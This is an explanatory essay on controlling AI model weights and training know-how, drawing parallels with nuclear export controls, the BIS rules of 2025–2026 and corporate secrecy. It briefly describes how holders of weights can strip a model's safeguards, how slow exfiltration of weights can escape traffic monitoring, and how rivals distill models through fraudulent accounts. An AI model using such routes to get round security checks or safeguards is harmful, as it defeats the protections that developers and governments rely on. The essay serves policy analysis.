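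AI companies also give away complete working models, which no government has done with a bomb. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it led the models with public weights on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company left material on cyberattacks out of the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

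Governments built the first nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, with staff they had cleared, but private companies build the strongest AI models and recruit researchers from all over the world. A government that wants to protect model weights and know-how therefore has to rely on firms that make their money by selling the public access to their models.

### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to any foreign country. Closed models are those whose developers have not published the weights, and the rule applied if training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations. It also covered weights trained abroad on computing equipment under American control, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions extend to a customer's copies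 of a supplied plant.

BIS gave two main reasons for controlling model weights. Thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, so a single leak might be permanent. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS would normally have refused licences for recipients based outside the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories. Companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

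The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model no more capable than the best published one, because nobody would need to steal it. Each strong public release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. If the rule had still applied in November 2026, Moonshot could have loosened American export controls by publishing a model's weights in China.

A count of operations is far more precise than the suppliers' phrase "specific information required", and a company can check it against its own records. But it turned out to be a poor measure of what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The rule would not have covered those models.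 The Bureau of Industry and Security had expected that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

The licence requirement did not apply to training know-how. An American engineer would not have needed a licence under this rule to explain to a foreign company how to train a model, whereas Part 810 covers the same kind of advice about reactors. The rule addressed know-how only in its security conditions for large data centres abroad, which classed "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential, along with the weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces these conditions.

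### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The status of model weights was left unclear because, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out, BIS had not specifically addressed them. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it were not.

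On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "algorithmic theft" among the activities that an adversary's advanced AI could support. The American government therefore still regards the theft of AI methods as a threat, but no longer has a general licence requirement for weights.

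At the end of 2026, an American company can therefore usually send its weights abroad without a licence, although older prohibitions on helping weapons programmes and supplying blacklisted recipients still apply. The deemed-export rule still covers other listed technology in an AI laboratory, but a foreign researcher does not need a licence just to work with the weights. Few foreign researchers would have needed one under the 2025 rule either, because it exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 friendly places. A visiting student might not have qualified for the exemption.

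The government can also restrict a single company's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities. According to *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (ABC News, 2026), the directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries. Two weeks later the White House was also seeking limits on OpenAI's models, and opposition was growing (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).

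The directive went much further than the 2025 rule, which had put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, where the customer never receives the weights. A company therefore has to check both the published control list and any orders addressed to it.

### Guarding the weights

Like Urenco and its subcontractors, AI companies are responsible for most of their own security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to hire specialists from the intelligence services. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state espionage, told reporters that foreign states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider has an interest in saying this, but the companies evidently take the danger seriously.

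The 2025 security conditions required operators abroad to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used. Operators also had to work out how fast each connection needed to send data and cap it at that rate. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

Sending a one-terabyte file over six months takes a steady flow of about half a megabit a second, roughly 1/2,000 of the gigabit line's capacity. A busy AI service sends more than that in ordinary answers, so monitoring the volume of traffic alone will not reveal a theft this slow. Rate limits also do little to stop an employee whose job includes handling the weights. Khan had this kind of access to the German designs through his job as a translator.

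A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Selling access to a model over the internet is a form of black-box supply, because the customer can use the model but cannot inspect how it works. Uranium from a black-box enrichment plant does not teach the customer how to make a rotor, but a model's answers can be used to train another model, which is called distillation. The 2025 rule was meant to prevent weight theft and did not address distillation, which a company can limit only by watching its customers more closely or giving them less.

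### Foreign researchers and travel

AI laboratories depend on foreign researchers, so a government that kept foreigners out to protect training know-how would deprive the laboratories of people they need. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American companies can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet individuals according to risk.

The 2025 security conditions already contained a version of this for data centres. They ruled out unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another country under an American arms embargo. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed further checks. These tests depend on work history rather than nationality, which avoids the main fault the Dutch courts found in the ban on Iranian students. They would still miss someone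 like Khan, who had no known link to a weapons programme when he was hired.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such advice makes recruitment and casual conversation at conferences less likely, but it does not prevent video calls. It also keeps the researchers from learning what their American colleagues are doing.

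### What companies keep to themselves

No law like the American "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons covers AI research, so companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. Physicists did the same in 1940 when they held back their fission papers.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

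That may well be true, but the redactions make it harder for anyone else to check an estimate that matters to public safety, and the company that chose what to remove benefits from the secrecy. Letting METR see the data was a reasonable compromise, since at least one outside body could judge the evidence.

The second decision was about cryptography. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They informed the American government first and did not name the algorithms or publish their techniques. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

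Secrecy has a clear purpose here, because each month of it gives users more time to replace the vulnerable methods, but it may not last. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, and others could do the same, especially now that they know such weaknesses exist. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, though their statement announced no pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the work, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

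### The cases for and against control

The best argument for controlling weights is that a leak is irreversible and gives the recipient a working model at once. A thief doesn't need the years of practice that slowed buyers of Khan's centrifuges. A licence requirement limited to a few closed models, as BIS designed its rule, would also leave most of the industry alone.

The main argument against such protection is that it may be brief. Once a published model is as capable as the stolen one, the secret is worthless, and the best public weights are only some months behind the leading closed models. A stricter rule would also lose some benefits of publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that small research groups use published weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and that small firms have built leading translation programs with them. In 2025 it judged that these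 benefits outweighed the risks "for now", at a time when it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A few months' delay is worth having if someone uses the time, for example to replace weak encryption or repair software before attackers have the same model. The case for controlling training know-how is weaker, because it would mean licensing conversations among thousands of researchers who change jobs often, to protect methods that rivals may match within months. Companies can still restrict their most valuable methods to the few people who need them, and they have a commercial reason to do so even if the government doesn't require it.
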